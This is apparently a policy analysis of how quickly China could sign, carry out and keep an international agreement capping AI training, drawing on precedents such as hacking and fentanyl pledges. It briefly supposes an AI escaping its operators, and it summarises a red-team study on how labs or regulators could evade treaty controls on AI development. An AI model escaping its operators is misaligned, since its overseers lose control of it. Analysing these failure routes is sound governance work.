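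Xi's speech fits the leader model, while the two years of implementation plans that followed fit the bureaucratic one. Xi made the promise first and had the agencies settle its meaning afterwards, reversing the order of the stages. An AI agreement could begin the same way, with a statement of principle at a summit.

The first deadline in China's carbon pledge was ten years away, so a delay of one or two years mattered little. A cap on AI training would have to take effect within months. The pledge also promised new business to makers of solar panels and batteries, but a cap on computing power would have fewer obvious winners. AI is easier to limit in one respect, because perhaps a few dozen Chinese organisations can train very large models, while carbon policy reaches millions of factories, vehicles and buildings.

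### Six clearances and a deadline

A simple calculation shows how consultation slows a government even when no official is being obstructive. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose that six agencies, as many as went to Geneva, must each clear a text, and that each has an 80% chance of doing so within a month. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all six clear it in that month is

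0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

Each agency will probably be on time, yet the text will probably be late.

The delay need not be long. If an agency that misses the first month has the same 80% chance of finishing in each later month, all six will finish within two months 78% of the time and within three months 95% of the time. The average wait is about two months.

Amendments lengthen the wait. Suppose any agency's objection changes the wording, so all six have to review the text again. The chance that all six approve is then 26% each month, and the average wait rises to nearly four months (1 ÷ 0.26).

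A deadline from Xi might raise each agency's chance of finishing within the month to 95%, because no minister wants to be responsible for a delay. The chance that all six finish in time would then be 74% (0.95⁶). A powerful coordinator such as He Lifeng could help by reducing the number of agencies that must consent. With three agencies at 80% each, the chance that all finish in time would be 51% (0.8³).

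The assumption of independence is doubtful, because all six agencies watch the same leaders for signals. Suppose that half the time they know Xi wants the text, and all six clear it in time. The other half of the time they know he does not much care, and each has a 60% chance of clearing it in time. Each agency still clears its texts 80% of the time overall. But the chance that all six finish within the month is now 52%, twice the original figure, because success is certain when Xi cares and only about 5% likely when he does not.

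The same draft can also make one agency more likely to agree and another less likely. A draft that relied on testing models instead of counting chips might please MIIT, which protects Chinese chipmakers, but alarm the CAC, which would not want foreigners near its censorship systems. If each of the six agencies has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree could be anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how their decisions are correlated.

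Agencies can also meet a deadline by agreeing on less, since a vague text is easier to approve. The incident channel may be an example. A deadline can therefore speed up agreement but slow down implementation.

### A 2029 agreement under both models

In Plan A, the two governments agree to declared chips, licensed datacentres and foreign inspectors in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. The durations below are rough guesses, counted from Xi's decision, which the table places in January 2029.

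| Stage | Leader model | Bureaucratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Complete in January 2029 | Complete in January 2029 |
| Position | 1 month | 6 months |
| Text | 3 to 6 months | 12 to 18 months |
| Signature | May to August 2029 | July 2030 to January 2031 |
| Carrying out | 12 to 24 months | 24 to 48 months |
| Limits in full effect | May 2030 to August 2031 | July 2032 to January 2035 |

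For the leader model, the time to carry out the agreement is the one to two years Scott Alexander estimates for preparing the monitoring technology. For the bureaucratic model, the low estimate is close to the two years between Xi's carbon speech and the main industrial plan, and the high estimate is the four years China's ethics review rules took. The CAC has made its own rules faster, but that is a poor guide to an agreement that involves many other bodies. The guess for agreeing a text under the bureaucratic model may even be too short, since the nuclear test ban talks lasted more than two and a half years, though they involved many more countries.

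China could plausibly sign an agreement in 2029 if the leader model is right. Under the bureaucratic model, signing that year would require Xi to decide between late 2027 and mid-2028, soon after the next Party congress and while ministries were getting new leaders. In either case, the timetable is most likely to slip after signing. The limits would take full effect in May 2030 at the earliest under the leader model, which may be too late if superintelligence arrives that year.

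Some parts of the agreement could take effect much sooner. Xi could order the few companies that train the largest models to stop their biggest runs, and regulators know who those companies are. If the suspension of Ant Group's share offering is a guide, a halt to large training runs might take a week or two.

Declaring the chips would take far longer than the halt, because officials would have to count grey-market hardware, provincial datacentres and machines held by the PLA's suppliers. Moving the chips to licensed sites would then require buildings, electricity and engineers. A planner who treats China as one actor will tend to assume that all of these tasks could be done as quickly as the halt.

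The table omits a risk from American politics. A new US president will take office in January 2029 and may need months to appoint negotiators. The first AI dialogue did not continue after the previous change of president. If Xi refused outright, as Friedman thinks he might, the process would never begin.

### Would a crisis shorten the stages?

Defenders of such scenarios can reply that the usual pace of Chinese policymaking is a poor guide to an emergency. If an AI escaped its operators and caused a disaster, leaders would pay attention at once, agencies would stop arguing over wording, and companies would be afraid to disobey. The players in Kokotajlo's wargames often behave this way, and China dropped zero-Covid almost as abruptly.

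The aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis partly supports this reply. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958 without success. In July 1963, nine months after the crisis, their negotiators finished a treaty in Moscow in less than two weeks. They did so by leaving out underground tests, for which Washington had insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union. The crisis helped them agree quickly on what each side could check from outside, but Plan A depends on inspectors being inside.

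The start of the Covid-19 epidemic shows where the Chinese system might be slow in a crisis. Around the end of 2019, police in Wuhan reprimanded doctors who had warned colleagues about a new illness. Xi's first public instruction on the outbreak came weeks later, on 20 January 2020. The authorities then moved quickly, sealing off the city of 11 million people three days after his instruction. A company or province whose AI had gone wrong would have similar reasons to keep quiet, and a delay of weeks might matter more with AI.

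A crisis can therefore cut the time needed to settle a position from months to days, and it can make a training halt almost immediate. It speeds up the chip declaration much less, because frightened officials may work longer hours but may also hide chips they should not have bought. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, so it would still have to be built before engineers could install it.

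Preparation would probably save more time than fear would. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban treaty had five years of drafts and arguments to draw on. Comparable preparation for AI would include a shared definition of a serious incident, tests that both countries' experts accept, and a register of large datacentres that each government keeps for its own use. China could build its register without any agreement with Washington. The register would take the longest to assemble, so starting it early would save the most time.

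## How far could others rely on a Chinese commitment?

A register of datacentres would help China carry out an AI agreement sooner, but other governments would also want to know whether China would keep to it for years. Political scientists call a commitment credible when others can rely on it because breaking it would be damaging, difficult or quickly noticed. A sincere promise may not be credible if the leader lacks the control to deliver it. Inspections that would catch cheating can make a promise credible even when nobody trusts the leader who made it.

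### Three ways to break a promise

Xi may change his mind about a commitment. He might accept a cap on AI training because he fears losing control of AI, then decide two years later that he fears the American military more. Or he may stand by his decision while agencies and companies fail to carry it out, perhaps because a province leaves a favoured company's datacentre off the register. His successor may also see no reason to keep the commitment.

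| Failure | Model that makes it likelier | Why | What other countries would probably notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader changes his mind | Leader model | Nobody at home can hold him to his word | A sudden and general stop |
| Agencies or companies do not comply | Bureaucratic model | They have their own aims, and the centre cannot watch them all | Scattered breaches that officials deny or do not know about |
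| A successor drops the promise | Leader model | The promise depends on one man's authority | A loss of interest after a change of leader |

Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. The threat of sanctions might stop Xi from deliberately breaking a promise. It would do much less to stop a breach he didn't know about, and it might give officials another reason to hide it from him.

Agreements have survived changes of leader in communist states. The Soviet Union kept to the 1963 test ban treaty after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him the following year. China stopped testing nuclear weapons under Jiang Zemin and has kept to that through two changes of leader, unless the American accusation that it secretly tested one in 2020 is correct. But Xi has not chosen a successor, so foreign governments cannot learn the next leader's views in advance. A Plan A agreement signed in 2029 would have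 to last until 2040, when Xi would turn 87.

### Who could punish Xi?

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, explained in 1994 how a leader can make a threat believable. If a leader publicly threatens another country and then backs down, voters or rivals may punish him for looking weak or incompetent. Fearon called this punishment an audience cost. The other country knows the leader risks this punishment, so it takes his threat more seriously.

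The same reasoning can apply to promises. Suppose that a leader would gain B by breaking one. At home he would pay a cost H with probability p, and abroad he would pay a cost F with probability q. He keeps the promise when

B < pH + qF.

If nobody at home can punish the leader, pH is close to zero, and only punishment from abroad can deter him from breaking the commitment. The inequality covers only breaches the leader chooses, because a ministry that ignores his order isn't weighing what he would gain or lose.

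Fearon's theory led many scholars to expect that democracies would be more believable than autocracies. Jessica Weeks, another political scientist, replied in 2008 that some autocrats also face an audience, made up of senior officials who could remove them. These officials must be able to plot without the leader finding out and to keep their careers after his fall, and foreign governments must be able to see that he is vulnerable. Khrushchev's case met these conditions. The men who removed him had first secured the support of the secret police, and nearly all the top officials kept their jobs.

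Weeks tested the idea on military disputes between 1946 and 1999, counting how often the target of a threat or use of force responded with military action. She assumed that targets would resist less when they believed the challenger. After allowing for relative power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute, she estimated that targets resisted about 27% of the time when the challenger was a democracy or a single-party state, compared with 48% when it was a personalist regime.

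China belonged with the single-party states for most of that period. Xi's choice of Standing Committee members and his removal of senior generals suggest that it has moved towards the personalist group. If it has, Weeks's results imply that other countries should find Xi's word less believable than Jiang's. Outsiders also struggle to judge how vulnerable Xi is, as the conflicting accounts of his position in 2025 showed.

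Her evidence concerns threats in military disputes, so it is weaker for AI agreements than it looks. It may be weak for threats as well. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser pointed out in 2012 that many of the disputes in this widely used dataset involved no clear demand backed by a threat, so a target's response is little evidence of whether it believed a threat.

In 2014, Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez compared how often different types of autocracy cooperated with other countries after the Cold War, using events that software had extracted from news reports. Single-party regimes cooperated more than personalist ones. Mattes and Rodríguez attributed this to single-party leaders being more accountable to their colleagues, less free to change policy and easier for outsiders to read. Xi's critics say he has weakened these qualities. But a count of cooperative acts does not show how many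 promises a government later broke.

Related research supports the same conclusion. Perry (2021), in *Credible Autocracies*, found that pairs of party-dominated autocracies came into conflict about as often as pairs of democracies. The economist Christopher Blattman, quoted in the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy's *Personalist Penalty*, argues that when power is personal, economic decisions depend on "one person's whims" and policy becomes unpredictable. He was discussing economic growth, but unpredictable policy would also worry a foreign negotiator.

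The Chinese public is another possible audience. Jessica Chen Weiss, a specialist on Chinese foreign policy, compared cases where Beijing allowed nationalist protests with cases where it prevented them. It let crowds attack the American embassy in 1999, after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, but kept protesters off the streets in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Weiss argues that allowing protests shows resolve, because the crowd might turn on the government if it backed down, while stopping them shows willingness to compromise.

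Nationalism would do little to make a Chinese promise to cap AI more believable. Nationalists might punish Xi for accepting American inspectors, but they would probably cheer if he expelled them. Their pressure makes Chinese threats more believable, but not Chinese concessions, unless the Party persuades people that the cap was China's own idea.

### Do many agencies make a promise last?

If the leader faces little punishment for breaking his word, the bureaucracy might still hold him to it by making policy hard to reverse. George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) is the standard account of this effect. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. The more veto players a system has, and the further apart their preferences are, the harder it is to change any policy, including a promise already in force.

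One side in the debate over China argues that a commitment would last because so many agencies would be involved in it. By the time six agencies have agreed on an AI cap, they will have written regulations, trained inspectors and built budgets that depend on it. The CAC would not willingly give up a new power to license datacentres. Reversing the policy would take as much drafting and bargaining as making it, and few officials would want to start.

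The opposing view is that Chinese agencies are not veto players. MIIT can hold up the CAC's draft, but neither can refuse a clear order from a superior they share. Foreign governments would therefore face the delays of a divided bureaucracy without getting durable commitments. Giving the Standing Committee a real vote would change little. In Tsebelis's theory, a veto player adds no stability if its preferences fall within the range already covered by existing veto players, and most of the committee's members owe their careers to Xi.

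The end of zero-Covid suggests that a Chinese commitment may not outlast the leader's support for it. Three years of routine and a huge testing industry did not keep the policy in place once Xi had dropped it.

However, the two sides are partly talking about different kinds of commitment. Some continue by default. For example, a chemical stays on a control list until an official removes it, and a datacentre's licence conditions stay in force. Others require officials to keep acting, such as by meeting every month, answering foreign requests or prosecuting people, so officials can end them by doing nothing. A bureaucracy should protect the first kind much better than the second, and China's record on drugs suggests that it does.

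### The pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. Both governments still accepted ordinary spying for national security. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015* reports that they also promised to answer requests for help with cybercrime investigations and to set up a hotline.

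China was under pressure at the time. The United States had charged five PLA officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and by the summer of 2015 it appeared ready to impose sanctions just before Xi's first state visit to Washington. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Party's most senior officials, to negotiate, according to *A New Old Threat*, Segal and Laskai's policy brief on Chinese industrial espionage.

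The best measurements came from the security company FireEye. For *Redline Drawn* (2016), it tracked 72 hacking groups that it suspected of working in China or for its interests. It found 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*.

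Hacking fell steeply, but the decline began more than a year before the pledge. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, perhaps because the hackers wanted to avoid embarrassing him. It attributed the overall decline to Xi's reorganisation of the military, his campaign against officials who misused state resources, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure.

Others were less sure that the hacking had fallen as much as the counts indicated. Segal (2016) wrote in *Cyber Week in Review* that the hackers might have become better at avoiding FireEye, chosen fewer targets or met stronger defences. He also noted that the pledge covered only theft for commercial advantage, so a count of all break-ins could not show whether China was keeping it.

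The groups behaved differently after the pledge. Between the pledge and June 2016, 13 of them broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group went on attacking chemical companies with the same tools for two years, while another switched from American targets to Taiwan, India and Japan. FireEye described a mixture of soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, with varying amounts of direction from the state, and rejected the "myth of the monolith".

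Some of the hackers may not have been serving the state's purposes. The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 3* (2017) reported that local PLA units hacked to supplement their pay, and warned that Beijing might struggle to stop them even if it tried. Because the pledge included the word "knowingly", leaders who did not know what a unit was doing could say they had kept their promise.

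The American lawyer Jack Goldsmith, who had doubted the agreement, drew an unusual conclusion from the fall. In *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (2016), he argued that when the United States exposed the hackers, Xi learned things about his own military that he wanted to know. On this view, Washington was helping him control his subordinates more than forcing him to give something up.

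The improvement did not last. In November 2017 the US Justice Department charged three employees of the Chinese security firm Boyusec with hacking companies including Siemens and Moody's Analytics. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was violating the agreement, although he also said that attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*

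Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of commercial hacking. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have used the pledge to win credit for moving spying from the PLA to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security, which it had already planned to do. Or it may have kept the promise while relations were good and lost interest when the Trump administration imposed tariffs and blocked Chinese investment. Both explanations fit the leader model, since in each the breach is a choice made at the top. FireEye's evidence that groups behaved differently fits the bureaucratic model better, but it mostly comes from the first nine months after the pledge.

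Vague terms made it harder to settle the argument. *Careful what you wish for* (2018), from the American think tank CNAS, describes a grey zone in the agreement. Hackers who stole the design of a navigation system could have been working for the military, a company or both. An AI agreement that banned "dangerous" training without a numerical threshold would have the same weakness.

### Controls on fentanyl

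China's record on fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, is longer and easier to check. In 2016 and 2017, 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that American officials seized from incoming shipments came from China. Chemists got around the law by altering the molecule slightly, because each new version was legal until China listed it. After meeting President Trump in December 2018, Xi promised to control the whole class, including versions nobody had yet made, and the control took effect in May 2019.

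China kept its promise, and it worked, at least for the trade it covered. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) quotes the State Department's finding that officials have detected "almost no fentanyl" arriving directly from China since then. But Chinese suppliers switched to precursors, the chemicals Mexican criminal groups use to make the drug, and Americans kept dying from fentanyl made with Chinese ingredients.

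Cooperation then weakened for political reasons. In her testimony *The limits of renewed US-China counternarcotics cooperation* (Brookings Institution, 2024), the drugs researcher Vanda Felbab-Brown says that China had expected lower tariffs and less strategic rivalry in return for the 2019 control, but got neither. In August 2022 it suspended all cooperation on drugs in retaliation for US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Felbab-Brown says that for well over a year China also deliberately neglected to police its own traffickers.

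Biden and Xi agreed to resume counternarcotics cooperation in November 2023, and a joint working group met in January 2024. The United States lifted sanctions on a Chinese police forensic institute as part of the exchange. Before the announcement, Chinese authorities had warned chemical companies across the provinces that the government was watching their exports. One buyer with a stockpile in Mexico told a reporter that his shipments stopped, then resumed within weeks labelled as soap powder, according to a story carried by the Press Herald.

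The Chinese government has since added more controls. In November 2025 it began to require permits for exports of 13 chemicals to North America, and by September 2026 the number had reached 18, according to Boston 25 News' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Each addition came shortly before or after a meeting between Xi and Trump. The Spokesman-Review's *China restricts chemical exports to U.S. in fentanyl crackdown* reports that five agencies jointly announced the May 2026 addition, a week after the Beijing summit. This suggests that agencies can agree quickly when a summit requires it.

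Other countries can learn little about enforcement from controls on paper. Liu (2026), in *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, told Congress to look for refused export licences, seizures, prosecutions and closed companies. In one good example she gives, American prosecutors announced charges against the company Hubei Aoks in November 2024, and China's Ministry of Public Security told them that it had made arrests and dissolved the firm. In 2025 the State Department still called Chinese enforcement "uneven and opaque".

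Part of the problem is that China lacks the conspiracy laws that would let police act against someone who knowingly sells an unlisted chemical to a cartel, as Felbab-Brown, Caulkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Washington Can Do to Address Fentanyl Flows from China*. But in her testimony, Felbab-Brown doubted that a state with such extensive police powers could find no other charge.

American deaths from synthetic opioids have fallen by about half since their peak, to 37,393 in 2025. Some researchers think a fentanyl shortage helped, and that Chinese controls on precursors may have contributed to the shortage. Liu calls this plausible but unproven, because treatment, the overdose-reversal drug naloxone and events inside the cartels could all have played a part. The shortage also seems to have begun in mid or late 2023, possibly before cooperation resumed.

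When relations broke down, China's leadership stopped meetings, intelligence sharing and police cooperation, all of which needed continuing effort. The 2019 fentanyl control stayed in force, and direct shipments did not resume. The control may have lasted partly because it had become easy to keep, since traffickers had already found a better route through Mexico. Even so, an AI agreement would probably be more reliable if it consisted mostly of laws, licences and fixed equipment that stay in place unless someone acts to remove them.

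### How an AI treaty could fail inside China

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban the development of superintelligence for 20 years under an international treaty. Each country would have a regulator with "adequate independence" from political decisions and the power to license large training runs, stop projects and dissolve companies. A red-team study, which looked for weak points in the plan, examined how this would work in China. Its author wrote it during a short research contest run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation.

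The study's main objection is that China has no independent regulators and the Party does not want any. A treaty regulator would face pressure from the centre, provinces and companies. It might follow the rules at first, then let one laboratory understate a training run and another weaken a test. These concessions would add up until a company was close to superintelligence and the regulator either had not noticed or was helping to hide it.

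The suspension of Ant Group's share offering, the study's leading recent example, also shows that regulators can stop a powerful company when the leader wants them to. Dependence on the leader would do the most harm to a commitment if he wanted to cheat, and might even help if he wanted to comply.

Local government is a more persistent problem. Provincial leaders might protect a favored local AI company by managing inspections or filtering the information that reaches Beijing. Under the 2013–17 air pollution plan, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors to protect local industry, until the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the provinces.

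A company might also cheat without any official's help. The study describes a hypothetical laboratory that trains several models on grey-market chips, each just below the size that needs a licence, and later combines them into a much more capable system. Its internal safety committee, which has little power or independence, would approve the paperwork.

Even if all these bodies complied, China's leaders could still withdraw from a commitment. The study predicts that the temptation will grow as China learns to make its own advanced chips and needs foreign suppliers less. It proposes sanctions for leaving and benefits for staying, such as access to chips and to the best safety-tested models.

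The study draws on past cases in other industries and does not estimate how likely any of these failures is. It also cites civil nuclear power as a hopeful precedent. Chinese nuclear regulators answer to the Party too, but they work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the system has a good reputation. Competence and outside checks may therefore be realistic aims for an AI regulator even if independence is not.

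### What inspections and chip counts can fix

Supporters of Plan A have a strong reply to most of this, because its inspections and chip counts do not depend on trust. In the inequality above, inspection raises q, the chance that a breach brings a foreign penalty, which makes up for the missing punishment at home. Washington could check compliance with the 2019 fentanyl control by testing drugs at its own border, but training an AI model in China leaves no evidence there, so an AI agreement needs inspectors or monitoring devices.

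Inspection would also help against failures that Beijing did not intend. If Goldsmith was right about hacking, foreign evidence can show a Chinese leader what his subordinates are hiding. Kokotajlo points out that the government may not know where its chips are, so Xi himself might find an accurate count useful.

But every later check depends on the first declaration of chips. Chips at a PLA base would be especially hard to count, because the civilian agencies that signed the agreement could not let inspectors in. Better algorithms would also weaken a cap on chips, because they let a company train the same model with fewer. A cap that was strict in 2029 might be loose by 2032, even if every chip were where it should be.

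A chip count also cannot establish who is to blame. Suppose inspectors found 5,000 undeclared chips in Guizhou. The chips could belong to a secret state project or to a local company committing fraud, and Washington would probably assume a state project. An agreement could help by requiring the Chinese government to seize such chips within a fixed time. Prompt seizure would be good evidence that Beijing had not ordered the breach, while delay would suggest that it had.

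Inspection does not stop a leader from openly leaving an agreement. It would give others warning, but that is useful only if they have a response ready. Plan A relies on verification throughout, but its contributors gave the agreement only about even odds of lasting ten years intact.

### Six bodies at 90%

Small doubts about compliance add up in the same way as small delays in consultation. As an illustration, suppose that an agreement depends on the leader and five agencies, and that each complies with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that all six comply is

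0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, or 53%.

Now suppose that monitoring catches four out of five of each agency's lapses and the government corrects them. Each agency's effective compliance rate rises to 98%. If the leader's rate stays at 90%, the chance of full compliance becomes 0.9 × 0.98⁵, or about 81%.

Strong central priority instead ties the agencies' behaviour to the leader's. If they always comply when he does, the probability of full compliance rises to 90% and can go no higher, because it then depends only on his own reliability.

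| Assumption | Chance that all six comply |
|---|---|
| Each complies 90% of the time, independently | 53% |
| Monitoring raises the five agencies to 98% | 81% |
| Agencies always follow the leader | 90% |
| Lapses never happen at the same time | 40% |

In the worst case, shown in the last row, one agency's compliance makes another's breach more likely. That could happen if MIIT enforced the cap strictly on civilian companies and their most sensitive work moved to military suppliers.

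On the same figures, the chance that the leader withdraws is 10% if he can do so alone. If all five agencies had to consent, and each would independently do so half the time, the chance would fall to about 0.3% (0.1 × 0.5⁵). Agencies that could veto withdrawal would therefore make a Chinese promise far safer, but agencies that can only fail to carry it out make it less safe.

If 90% is the leader's chance of keeping a promise for a single year, and each year is independent, his chance of keeping it for ten years is only 35%. At 99% a year, it is 90%. An agreement doesn't need full compliance, however, since a few hundred missing chips would matter much less than a hidden datacentre.

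### American promises

Chinese negotiators also have reason to ask how far they can rely on American commitments. They believed their 2019 fentanyl control had earned them lower tariffs, which they did not get. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments said in May 2026 they would seek to cut tariffs on at least $30 billion of goods, and were still promising to work on it in September. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), published the day after the Shenzhen summit, lists new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the truce.

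The risk that a successor will abandon a commitment is more obvious in Washington than in Beijing, because American presidents are replaced on a fixed timetable. President Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris climate agreement and the nuclear deal with Iran, both of which Obama had joined. American companies and agencies can also fail to comply, and courts can undo what a president has arranged. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had used as leverage over fentanyl.

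The United States has veto players, but they mostly constrain joining a treaty rather than leaving one. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, which is why the Senate could reject the nuclear test ban in 1999. But President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. If Congress passed a law to put an AI agreement into effect, a later president would find it harder to undo, since only Congress or the courts could remove it.
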